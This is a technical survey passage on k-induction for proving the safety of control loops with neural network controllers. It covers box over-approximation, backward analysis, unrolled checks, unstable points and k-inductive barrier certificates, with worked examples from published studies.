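For the base case, X0 = [−0.7, 0.7]² lies in S. After one step, each coordinate has absolute value at most 0.636 · 1.4 = 0.891, so F(X0) also lies in S. This proves the system is safe forever using the original square, without trimming it to an octagon.

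This proof did not use the assumption that F(x) is safe, because F² maps all of S into S. For the same reason, the inductive step holds for any k with Fᵏ(S) ⊆ S. But assuming that the intermediate states are safe can reduce k considerably. For the cart in the square |x| ≤ 1, |v| ≤ 1, the smallest k with Fᵏ(S) ⊆ S is 13, and the assumption reduces the k needed to 7.

The two-step check has a margin of 0.19, while S₂, the largest inductive octagon, has none. But that margin has to cover the errors of both steps. If each step can be off by ε, the first error shrinks to 0.9ε by the end, so the total error can reach 1.9ε. The check therefore tolerates ε up to 0.1, which equals the margin of the best octagon.

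### How boxes destroy the proof

Suppose the verifier encloses the state in the tightest possible box after every step. The tilted square F(S) reaches 1.273 along each axis, so its tightest box is [−1.273, 1.273]².

The induction step assumes that the state after one step is safe, so the verifier may intersect this box with S. The intersection is S itself, so the second step starts from S again and gives the same box. That box extends outside S, as do the boxes for every k ≥ 3.

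The first box discards the shape of F(S). The point (1, 1), for example, is in the box and in S, but no state in S reaches it in one step. The next step from (1, 1) leaves S, so the verifier finds a spurious counterexample at every depth.

Over-approximation also affects the base case. As the previous section showed, boxes around the images of X0 leave S on the second step, so a base case checked box by box passes at k = 2 and fails at k = 3.

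The same thing can happen with any verifier that encloses the state after every step. Suppose that F̂ is monotone, meaning that a smaller input set never gives a result that sticks out of the result for a larger one. Step-by-step k-induction computes

T₀ = S, Tᵢ₊₁ = F̂(Tᵢ) ∩ S

and succeeds at k if F̂(Tₖ₋₁) ⊆ S. The set Tᵢ contains every state that ends a run of i + 1 safe states.

The check succeeds at k exactly when F̂ maps Tₖ₋₁ into itself. To prove this, we first show by induction that the sets never grow. The base case T₁ ⊆ T₀ holds because T₁ is part of S. If Tᵢ ⊆ Tᵢ₋₁, then F̂(Tᵢ) ⊆ F̂(Tᵢ₋₁) by monotonicity, so Tᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Tᵢ. Suppose the check succeeds, so F̂(Tₖ₋₁) ⊆ S. Then intersecting F̂(Tₖ₋₁) with S leaves it unchanged, so F̂(Tₖ₋₁) = Tₖ ⊆ Tₖ₋₁. Conversely, if F̂ maps Tₖ₋₁ into itself, then F̂(Tₖ₋₁) ⊆ Tₖ₋₁ ⊆ S, so the check succeeds.

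Step-by-step k-induction can therefore succeed only by finding a set that passes the ordinary one-step check. If S is a box and F̂ returns boxes, every Tᵢ is a box. No box larger than a point is inductive in the rotating example, so no k can work there. For the cart in its square, the sets shrink as the speed limit falls from 1 to 0.9, then 0.82, and approaches 0.5. But the computed position always exceeds 1 by a tenth of the current speed limit, because no box that allows motion is inductive for the cart.

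Unlike Sₖ, Tₖ₋₁ need not contain X0. With exact images in the rotating example, T₁ is the square with its corners cut off at |x₁ ± x₂| = 1.273, and the corners of X0 lie outside it. The proof is still sound because the base case covers the first states and the trajectory is in Tₖ₋₁ from time k − 1 on.

Some verifiers are not monotone. Suppose a tool relaxes ReLU(z) from below by the line z if U > −L, and by 0 otherwise. For z in [−1, 1] the lower bound is 0, but for the smaller range [−0.5, 1] it is −0.5. With such a tool, Tᵢ₊₁ may not be contained in Tᵢ. The tool can then intersect each new set with Tᵢ as well as with S, which is sound because the last state of a long safe run is also the last state of a shorter one. The sets then shrink again, and success again means that F̂ maps Tₖ₋₁ into itself.

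### The same rule for other quantities

Batz, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Latticed k-Induction with an Application to Probabilistic Programs*, prove a general version of this result. They replace sets of states by elements of a complete lattice, which is an ordered collection in which every group of elements has a greatest lower bound and a least upper bound. Let Φ be a monotone operation on the lattice and f a proposed upper bound on its least fixed point. Their rule for k = 2 is

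Φ(Φ(f) ⊓ f) ⊑ f,

where ⊑ is the order and a ⊓ b is the greatest lower bound of a and b. Each further value of k adds another round of applying Φ and combining the result with f. If the condition holds, f is a valid bound.

For a control loop, the elements are sets of states ordered by inclusion, so ⊓ is intersection, f = S, and Φ(A) = X0 ∪ F̂(A). The least fixed point of Φ contains every reachable state, and including X0 in Φ covers the base case. Batz and colleagues also prove that f passes the check at k exactly when the element that k − 1 rounds produce is inductive in the ordinary sense. *The Algebra of Iterative Constructions* (2026) proves the same rule by manipulating equations, without an index for the number of rounds, and lists probabilistic programs among its uses.

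Batz and colleagues' example is a program that flips a fair coin. On heads it stops, and on tails it adds 1 to a counter x and flips again. The claim is that, on average, the final value of x is at most 1 more than its current value.

The proof starts with the bound x + 1 for every state, running or stopped. One step back from a running state gives the average of x + 1 (heads) and x + 2 (tails), which is x + 1.5. This is larger than x + 1, so ordinary induction fails. For a stopped state, the exact answer is x, which is smaller than x + 1. Taking the smaller value in each state leaves x for stopped states and x + 1 for running ones. The next round gives running states the average of x and x + 2, which is x + 1, so the claim is 2-inductive. Combining with f made progress here because it kept the better bound for stopped states, whereas in the rotating example it returned S unchanged.

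### Searching backwards from the unsafe states

A verifier can also check the inductive step backward. It computes the states of S that can leave S in one transition, then the states of S that can reach one of those in one transition, and so on. If round k yields no states, no run can pass through k consecutive states of S and then leave, so the inductive step holds for k.

Boxes do better in this direction in the rotating example. The states that leave S through its top edge form a triangle at the corner (1, 1), and the smallest box around them is [0.571, 1]². The states of S that step into this box lie in the much smaller box [0.898, 1] × [−0.102, 0.102]. If the verifier keeps taking the smallest box, it finds non-empty boxes for five rounds and nothing in the sixth. By symmetry the other three edges behave alike, so the inductive step holds at k = 6. Because these boxes enclose the states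 to be excluded, what remains of S can have its corners missing, a shape that a single box around the safe states cannot represent. The base case must then cover six states, which requires tighter bounds than boxes around the images of X0.

Working backwards from a target set is harder with a neural controller because a ReLU has no inverse, so an output of 0 may come from any negative input. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Rober, Katz and colleagues, 2022) avoids inverting the network. For linear plants, the method first ignores the controller and computes the states from which some permitted action reaches the target. It then bounds the network by linear functions on that region and keeps the states from which some action within those bounds reaches the target. The result contains every state that the real controller sends to the target.

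Backward analysis can help when a robot passes an obstacle on the left or on the right depending on where it starts. A single convex set around all the robot's possible positions also covers the obstacle, so forward analysis reports a possible collision. Backward analysis instead computes the states that lead to the obstacle, and these may not include any starting state.

### Keeping the steps linked

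The other way to avoid the loss is to unroll the steps and bound Fᵏ as a single function of the first state. In the rotating example, the tightest box around F²(S) has half-width 0.81, so the check passes at k = 2. In practice, a verifier adds error by relaxing the ReLUs in both steps, and this error must stay below 0.19 for the check to pass, which may require splitting S.

If the proof needs the intermediate states, the verifier checks that for every x in S, at least one of F(x), …, Fᵏ⁻¹(x) is outside S or Fᵏ(x) is in S. This condition has the same form as the one for curved sets in the first section.

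Splitting also recovers part of the link between steps, even with boxes. The verifier cuts S into cells, follows each cell through two steps separately, and encloses it in a box after each step. With 16 cells, the largest computed coordinate is 1.0125, so the check narrowly fails. With 25 cells, it is 0.972, and the induction step holds at k = 2. The cell-deletion method from the previous section, also using the tightest boxes, failed with 64 cells and succeeded with 256. That method needs a set that passes in one step, which is more than 2-induction requires.

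*Polyhedral Enclosures* (2025) calls computing reachable sets step by step the concrete method and computing them by unrolling the symbolic method, and names scalability as the main difficulty of the symbolic one. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* calls unrolling over the whole horizon "one-shot" reachability. A compromise, which *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) uses for long horizons, is to unroll a small number of steps s, enclose the result in a simple set, and continue from there. Each subproblem then contains the network only s times, but the errors of the simple sets still accumulate.

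#### What unrolling costs

An unrolled check contains the controller k times. *BernBRS* (2026) shows how to merge K steps exactly into one network if the plant is affine. Each hidden layer contains the controller's neurons plus one neuron per state variable to copy the state forward. At each step, another layer clips the action to its limits, so a controller with R hidden layers becomes a network with K(R + 1) layers.

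The extra depth from unrolling loosens linear bounds. It also gives exact solvers more cases to handle, because a controller with N ReLUs has at most 2ᴺ on/off patterns of neurons, while k copies have up to 2ᵏᴺ. Most of these patterns never occur, but the solver has to rule them out. If every step has its own unknown disturbance, unrolling also adds inputs, which makes splitting them harder.

Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) measured how much unrolling helps in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*. Their controllers take camera images as input, but a second neural network generates those images from the state, so the guarantees hold only for generated images. Cai et al. distinguish one-step error, which arises within a control period, for example from bounding the action separately from the state, from multi-step error, which arises between periods when the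 method rounds the computed set outward to whole grid cells.

Their first test was an aircraft taxiing along a runway. The state consists of the distance from the centre line and the heading error, divided into a grid of 128 by 128 cells. They ran an earlier method and two versions of their own, one with a single step and one with two steps unrolled. In all three runs, the computed sets shrank until they stopped changing, which shows that the aircraft settles near the centre.

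| Method | Cells after two steps from a single cell | Cells in the final set |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier method | 55 | 661 |
| Plant and controller linked, one step | 40 | 383 |
| Two steps unrolled | 25 | 240 |

Combining the plant and controller into one function reduces one-step error, and unrolling that function then reduces multi-step error. α,β-CROWN could not bound the combined function here because the plant contains a tangent, and the initial bounds on the steering angle were so wide that the tangent became infinite. Cai and colleagues instead used an exact analysis of the ReLU network.

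The second test used a car that must brake before it reaches a stopped vehicle. The state is the distance and the speed, divided into a grid of 100 by 100 cells, and the controller is a convolutional network that acts 20 times per second. Simulations found 3,463 cells from which the car can crash. Of the remaining 6,537 cells, the one-step method proved none safe, unrolling two steps proved 384 safe, and unrolling three proved 2,669 safe.

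The slowest cells show the reason for the zero. Each cell covers 0.6 metres of position and 0.3 metres per second of speed. A car moving at up to 0.3 metres per second travels at most 1.5 centimetres in one control period. The computed set therefore extends slightly into the next cell, and rounding adds that entire cell, again with all speeds up to 0.3 metres per second. In the computation, the car advances 0.6 metres per period and crosses the 60-metre range in 5 seconds. A real car at 0.3 metres per second would need more than three minutes, even without braking.

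Three steps still left 3,868 cells undecided, and a fourth was impractical because the composed network became too slow to verify. Cai and colleagues then let the controller act less often, so that the state moved further between roundings. Three unrolled steps then left 7.4% of the cells undecided at 10 actions per second and 3.5% at 5, compared with 38.7% before. The controller became slightly worse, as the number of cells that crashed in simulation grew by 1.7% and 4.4%, respectively.

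### Unstable points

k-induction can fail even with exact bounds. Take F(x) = 1.1x with S = [−1, 1] and X0 = {0}. The system starts at 0 and stays there, so it is safe. But for any k, the trajectory starting at 1/1.1ᵏ⁻¹ has k states in S, the last of which is exactly 1, and then moves to 1.1. The inductive step therefore fails for every k. At k = 100 the counterexample starts at about 0.00008. Neither unrolling nor splitting removes these counterexamples, because they are real trajectories of F.

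This cannot happen in a finite system. Sheeran and her co-authors make their method complete for circuits by considering only runs that never repeat a state. A closed-loop map F allows only one next state, so its exit runs never repeat a state anyway, because a trajectory that returned to an earlier state would cycle inside S forever. With N safe states, every exit run has at most N states, and k = N + 1 is always enough. But an interval contains infinitely many states, and the exit runs that start near 0 can be arbitrarily long.

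The only inductive set that contains 0 and lies in S is {0}, which has no margin. By the results on robust safety, no verifier with any fixed error at 0 can prove this system safe, and a real plant would not stay at 0 for long. So in this example the failure of k-induction reflects a real weakness in the system.

k-induction can also fail on a system that is robustly safe. The ReLU loop from the previous section has F(x) = 2x − 1 for x above 2/3, so 1 is a fixed point and each step doubles the distance from it. Let S = [−2, 2] and X0 = [−0.5, 0.5]. The state 1 + 1/2ᵏ⁻¹ passes through k safe states, ending at 2, and then jumps to 3. Again no k works. But the system never comes near 1, and the interval [−0.9, 0.9] is inductive with a margin of 0.1. The unstable point at 1 is the only obstacle on that side, and its mirror image at −1 is the only one on the other. Cutting S down to exclude both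 points makes the ordinary one-step check succeed, whereas increasing k never does.

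## k-induction applied to neural controllers and barrier certificates

Only a few studies have applied k-induction to control loops that contain a neural network. In an early study, *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021) tested their tool whiRL 2.0 on three controllers for computer networks.

The tool starts at k = 1 and alternates between bounded model checking, which can disprove the property, and the inductive step, which can prove it. If neither succeeds, the tool raises k by one and repeats both until one does or time runs out.

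### Proving that a controller eventually reacts

One of the controllers, Aurora, sets the rate at which a computer sends data over the Internet. After every decision it receives three measurements: how fast the packet delay is changing, how the delay compares with the lowest delay so far, and the ratio of the sending rate to the rate at which packets arrive. Its input is the last ten sets of measurements, or 30 numbers. It has one hidden layer of 48 ReLUs and one output. A positive output raises the rate, and a negative output lowers it.

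Amir and colleagues proved two liveness properties of Aurora, which are claims that something desirable eventually happens. First, if the delay stays low and steady and all packets arrive, Aurora eventually raises its sending rate. Second, if the sending rate stays at least twice the arrival rate while the delay remains low, Aurora eventually lowers its sending rate. The second situation can arise in networks with little buffer space, which drop excess packets instead of queueing them.

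Aurora violates the first property if conditions stay good forever and it never raises its rate. Such a run would contain k consecutive states with good conditions and no rate increase for every k, so the verifier only has to show that no such sequence exists for some k. It does not need a base case, because the search covers runs from every state. The proof also gives a deadline, since Aurora must raise its rate at least once in any k consecutive decisions while conditions are good.

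whiRL 2.0 reduces the cost of putting k copies of the network into one query by linking the copies' inputs. Two consecutive inputs share nine of their ten sets of measurements, and the tool requires the shared values to agree. With k = 5, this leaves 42 free input values instead of 150.

The first property took a few seconds to prove with k = 2. The second took about 4.5 hours with k = 5 on a six-core desktop. Both proofs assume that network conditions persist, so they do not cover how Aurora's own rate changes affect those conditions.

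### Safety results at k = 1

Amir and colleagues also studied the safety property that Aurora never lowers its rate in excellent conditions, which earlier work had shown to be false. Every state counts as an initial state for Aurora, so a safety property holds exactly when no state violates it, and checking that takes only one copy of the network.

whiRL 2.0 instead looks for a weaker claim that is true. It runs a binary search over the size of the decrease, and asks the verifier Marabou at each step whether the network can lower the rate by that much in excellent conditions. Within seconds, the search returns a bound on the worst decrease. A second search finds how high the ratio of sending to arrival rate has to be for Aurora always to lower its rate.

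Amir and colleagues call this procedure invariant inference, but each bound describes a single evaluation of the network over a range of inputs. For a system with restricted starting states, one would still have to prove that the states within the bound form an inductive set.

Amir and colleagues trained several copies of Aurora on the same data until they earned similar rewards, but the bounds revealed a difference between them. In some copies, whether the controller failed to lower its rate depended only on how many times larger the highest recent ratio of sending rate to arrival rate was than the lowest. In others, it depended on the actual values of those ratios. Controllers with similar rewards can therefore behave very differently on inputs outside their training data.

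The second controller, Pensieve, chooses the resolution of each piece of a streamed video. Downloads end after finite time, so all of its properties are safety properties. Earlier work had disproved the property that Pensieve raises the resolution when conditions are excellent. Earlier tools had found neither a proof nor a counterexample for the property that it lowers the resolution when conditions are poor.

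whiRL 2.0 proved this second property with k = 1 in about 20 minutes, under several assumptions. Each piece of video lasts 4 seconds and takes between 4 and 15 seconds to download. The queries covered these download times in steps of 0.1 seconds, with the same time for all eight recent downloads. The formal condition is that the network never prefers the highest resolution in these circumstances. This again appears to need only one evaluation of the network, so it says little about how well k-induction handles a loop.

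The third controller, DeepRM, assigns queued jobs to a computer cluster. Amir and colleagues proved that when all queued jobs are identical, DeepRM always gives a higher probability to scheduling the second job in the queue than to waiting, even if the cluster has no free resources. The proof took seconds and did not use k-induction.

### A docking controller that a verifier could handle

*Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* (Mandal, Newell and colleagues, 2024) used k-induction to prove progress towards the target in the spacecraft docking task. This is the same task for which one-step certificates proved both safety and arrival in the section on strengthening.

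The simplest measure of progress is the distance to the target, but a spacecraft may first have to stop moving away before it can come closer. The condition therefore requires that, after k steps, either |x| + |y| or the sum of the absolute velocities in the two directions has fallen by more than a fixed ε > 0. If this holds everywhere, the spacecraft eventually moves closer, because the velocity sum cannot be negative and so cannot keep falling by more than ε forever.

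The first controller had two layers of 256 neurons, and verification took a long time. In many regions, the verifier found counterexamples at every k that Mandal and colleagues tried. In one counterexample, the spacecraft starts about 0.7 metres from the target, almost at rest. It moves steadily away and turns back only after many steps. This counterexample is real, so tighter bounds cannot remove it.

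Mandal and colleagues then changed the training:

- They cut the starting distance from up to 150 metres to up to 5 metres, and trained with a docking radius of 0.25 metres instead of 0.5.
- They removed the spacecraft's speed and its current speed limit from the network's inputs, which still included the two velocity components.
- They based the distance reward on |x| + |y|, to match the condition they wanted to prove, and made it increase more steeply near the target.
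- They reduced the layers from 256 neurons to 20 and replaced the tanh activations with ReLUs, which Marabou supports.

The new controller flies almost straight to the target from the same starting state. Mandal and colleagues checked positions up to 25 metres from the target in each direction and velocities up to 0.2 metres per second in each direction. They began with 25 subregions, tried values of k from 1 to 20 in each, and split a subregion further if the verifier timed out.

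This gave 71 subregions, and the verifier proved the condition in all of them. The k it needed ranged from 1 to 12, with a median of 3 and an average of 5. Half of the subregions took less than 2 seconds each, but the slowest took 72 minutes, and the total was about 3.8 hours.

The subregions near the target were the hardest to prove, possibly because the spacecraft has little distance or speed left to lose there. When it is at rest exactly at the target, neither sum can fall, so the condition is false and the proved subregions cannot include that state.

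#### What the progress condition leaves open

The condition does not guarantee that the spacecraft docks. It still allows the spacecraft to alternate between a state 3 metres away with a velocity sum of 0.1 and a state 2 metres away with a velocity sum of 0.2. The distance falls on the way in and the velocity falls on the way out, so each half of the cycle counts as progress. To exclude this, Mandal and colleagues state a second condition, that once a spacecraft starts to approach the target, it gets closer by at least ε within some number of steps, but they leave the proof to future work.

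The argument also requires that the spacecraft stay within the positions and velocities that the verifier covered. This is an invariance claim that the k-induction checks do not prove. They also do not prove that the spacecraft obeys its speed limit, which is the task's safety requirement.

Mandal and colleagues also tried to prove docking with a grid. They drew an arrow from each cell to every cell the spacecraft could reach from it in one step. A graph without cycles would have ruled out endless wandering, but they kept finding cycles, which became longer as they refined the grid. A cycle of cells need not correspond to any real trajectory, because the graph does not record where in a cell the spacecraft arrives.

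In both studies, all the proofs with k above 1 concern progress. The published safety proofs with larger k mostly use barrier certificates.

### Barrier certificates that may rise for a few steps

An ordinary barrier certificate in its most common form must not increase at any step. Anand, Murali and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems via k-Inductive Barrier Certificates*, relaxed this requirement. For some k ≥ 1 and ε ≥ 0, their function B has to satisfy four conditions:

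1. B(x) ≤ 0 for every initial state.
2. B(x) > (k − 1)ε for every unsafe state.
3. B(F(x)) ≤ B(x) + ε for every state.
4. B(Fᵏ(x)) ≤ B(x) for every state.

So B may rise by up to ε in each step, as long as it is no higher after k steps than it was at the start. For k = 1, condition 4 is the ordinary requirement that B not rise in any step.

These conditions prove safety because B is at most 0 at time 0 by condition 1, and therefore at every multiple of k by condition 4. There are k − 1 states between consecutive multiples, and B rises by at most ε per step by condition 3, so it never exceeds (k − 1)ε. B is larger than this at every unsafe state, so the system never reaches one.

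The certificate also defines an ordinary inductive set, although nobody has to write it down. Let A be the set where B ≤ 0, and take the union of A, F(A), …, Fᵏ⁻¹(A). One step maps each set to the next and the last one back into A. The union is therefore inductive, and B is at most (k − 1)ε on it.

*k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics* requires condition 3 only where B ≤ (k − 1)ε and condition 4 only where B ≤ 0, because the proof uses them only there. These weaker requirements make certificates easier to find.

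#### A square certificate for the rotating example

In the rotating example, F(x) = 0.9·R·x on the square S = [−1, 1]², let

B(x) = max(|x₁|, |x₂|) − 0.7.

The sets where B is below a given value are squares, and no square larger than a point is inductive for this system. B therefore cannot serve as a one-step certificate. With k = 2 and ε = 0.3, however, it satisfies the relaxed conditions:

- In X0 = [−0.7, 0.7]², B is at most 0.
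- Outside S, B is greater than 0.3, which is (k − 1)ε.
- Condition 3 is needed where B ≤ 0.3, which is exactly S. One step increases the larger coordinate by at most 27.3% there, so B rises by at most 0.273.
- Two steps multiply the larger coordinate by 0.81, so B does not rise.

A numerical verifier would still have trouble with condition 4. The origin is a resting point, so B has the same value there before and after the two steps. The condition therefore holds with no slack, and any error there makes the check fail. The same happens at every resting point where B ≤ 0.

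The safety proof requires only that B(Fᵏ(x)) ≤ 0 whenever B(x) ≤ 0, which is weaker than condition 4. In the example, two steps map the square of half-width 0.7 to one of half-width 0.567, so the weaker condition holds with a slack of 0.133.

#### Assuming k safe states

Conditions 3 and 4 limit how far B can rise between checks, but they do not use the assumption that the intermediate states are safe. *A Scenario Approach for Synthesizing k-Inductive Barrier Certificates* (Murali, Trivedi and Zamani) uses a version closer to the original k-induction rule. If B is at most some threshold γ at k consecutive states, it must also be at most γ at the next state. B can rise by any amount as long as it stays at or below γ.

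This version makes the search harder. Suppose that B is a polynomial with unknown coefficients. Conditions 3 and 4 are linear in those coefficients, but the new condition is an "if … then" statement. Murali and colleagues replace it with a stronger inequality,

γ − B(Fᵏ(x)) ≥ τ₀(γ − B(x)) + … + τₖ₋₁(γ − B(Fᵏ⁻¹(x))),

where the multipliers τ₀, …, τₖ₋₁ must be at least 0. If B is at most γ at the first k states, the right side is at least 0, so B is at most γ at the next state too. But the multipliers are also unknown, and the inequality multiplies them by the unknown coefficients of B. The problem is therefore no longer convex, and a local solution need not be the best one. Murali and colleagues alternate between fixing the multipliers to solve for B and fixing B to solve for the multipliers.

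They assume the plant's equations are unknown and work from simulated runs that start at random states. Their guarantee is therefore statistical, and it also requires a known limit on how steeply the functions in the conditions can change. If the search fails, one can draw more samples, use a higher-degree polynomial or increase k. In their experiments, increasing k was efficient because it sometimes gave the inequalities more slack without extra samples.

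Bak's earlier *t-Barrier Certificates* applies the idea to continuous time, using a rule that combines symbolic reasoning with reachability analysis over a limited time, starting from the barrier. *Formal Synthesis of Safety Controllers via k-Inductive Control Barrier Certificates* (Ren, Lin and Ding, 2025) uses a k-inductive certificate to design a controller instead of checking a given one.

### Learning a certificate from one trajectory

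The 2026 paper on neural certificates trains a network to be the function B. Its method also works without the plant's full equations, provided that the designer can list every term that may appear in them, such as x₁, x₂² or sin(x₁). The next state is then an unknown matrix times the vector of these terms.

Each observed step of the system gives linear equations for the entries of that matrix. If there are as many independent steps as terms, the equations determine the matrix exactly. For a list of six terms, seven consecutive states are enough, since they give six steps. The method requires noise-free measurements and a list that omits no term. Extra terms are harmless because their coefficients come out as zero.

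The training then follows the counterexample loop from the section on strengthening, using the recovered equations. The paper describes three systems, each with two state variables and ε = 0.1.

| System | Terms in the list | Observed states | k | Hidden neurons in B | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial equations | 5 | 6 | 3 | 2 | Z3 |
| Pendulum | 4 | 5 | 2 | 32 | dReal |
| Exponential and trigonometric equations | 6 | 7 | 2 | 4 | dReal |

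dReal is one of the solvers with a tolerance δ described in the section on margin. For the third system, it rejected the first candidate and accepted the second. The polynomial system needed seven candidates.

In all three cases, the solver found a state where the same function B violates the ordinary one-step conditions. This does not prove that the systems have no one-step certificate, because a different function might work. The paper also reports that searches with the relaxed conditions generally took fewer rounds than searches for one-step certificates and sometimes succeeded with the first candidate.

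The paper assumes that the system never leaves the region where the solver checks the conditions, which is the square [−2, 2]² in these tests. The third system breaks this assumption, because under the published equations the trajectory from the initial state (1, −1.5) passes x₁ = 2 at step 26. Both variables keep growing after that, so this trajectory never reaches the unsafe region, but the certificate does not prove this. A complete proof would need a larger region or a separate argument about trajectories that leave the square.

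None of the three systems has a neural controller. The pendulum's controller is linear, and the only network is the certificate. With a neural controller, condition 4 would contain k copies of the controller, which is the drawback of unrolling described in the previous section.

### Certificates for random systems

In the 2022 version by Anand and colleagues, which covers random disturbances, B is never negative, is at most ε on the initial states and is at least 1 on the unsafe states. Its average value may rise by at most c in one step and may not rise over k steps. The system then stays safe forever with probability at least

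1 − kε − k(k − 1)c/2.

This formula comes from splitting the trajectory into k interleaved sequences. The first contains the states at times 0, k, 2k and so on, the second those at times 1, k + 1, 2k + 1 and so on. Along each sequence, B is never negative and does not rise on average, so the probability that it reaches 1 is at most its average starting value. For the sequence that starts at time r, that average is at most ε + rc. Adding these bounds for r = 0 to k − 1 gives kε + k(k − 1)c/2.

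Anand and colleagues apply k-induction to their seven-state system, which is safe with probability 0.99 but has no linear one-step certificate. The linear function B(x) = 0.1x + 0.01 works with k = 3. From the initial state 0.2, where B is 0.03, the average of B rises to 0.05 after one step, then falls to 0.037 after two and just under 0.03 after three. With ε = 0.05 and c = 0.02, the formula guarantees safety with probability at least 0.79. Because B is only 0.03 at the initial state, ε can be lowered to 0.03, which raises the guarantee to 0.85.

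Larger k weakens this guarantee if ε and c stay the same. With ε = 0.05 and c = 0.02, the formula gives 0.04 for k = 8 and a negative number for k = 9. A larger k therefore helps only if it allows a function with smaller ε or c, or if no certificate exists for smaller k.

The search method of Anand and colleagues requires polynomial dynamics, but dynamics with a ReLU controller are not polynomial. *k-Inductive and Interpolation-Inspired Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2025) uses several functions instead of one to bound the probability of reaching an unsafe state. It extends Oumer and colleagues' method for deterministic systems, which applies the functions one after another.

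### Safety proofs with a neural controller in the loop

There is little published evidence that k-induction with k above 1 can prove the safety of a system with a neural controller. The main example is *Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Verification of DNN-Controlled Systems* (Zhi, Wang and colleagues, 2024). The certificates for oscillators and traffic networks from the section on strengthening also prove safety with k above 1, but they only work for monotone systems.

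Zhi and colleagues consider a trained controller that reads the state with random errors, for example from imperfect sensors. Their tool, UniQQ, first trains a neural certificate that would prove the system safe for every possible error. If this fails, it trains certificates that give lower and upper bounds on the probability of staying safe forever. If the lower bound is too low to be useful, it instead bounds the probability of staying safe for a limited time. In the first two stages, it can use k-inductive versions of the certificate conditions, which are easier to satisfy.

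Zhi and colleagues tested UniQQ on four classic control tasks, where the k-inductive versions reduced verification effort by 25% on average. This figure does not measure how often a larger k produces a proof when one-step certificates fail. The method also assumes that the system never leaves the state space over which it checks the certificate, an assumption that fails in the 2026 paper's third example.
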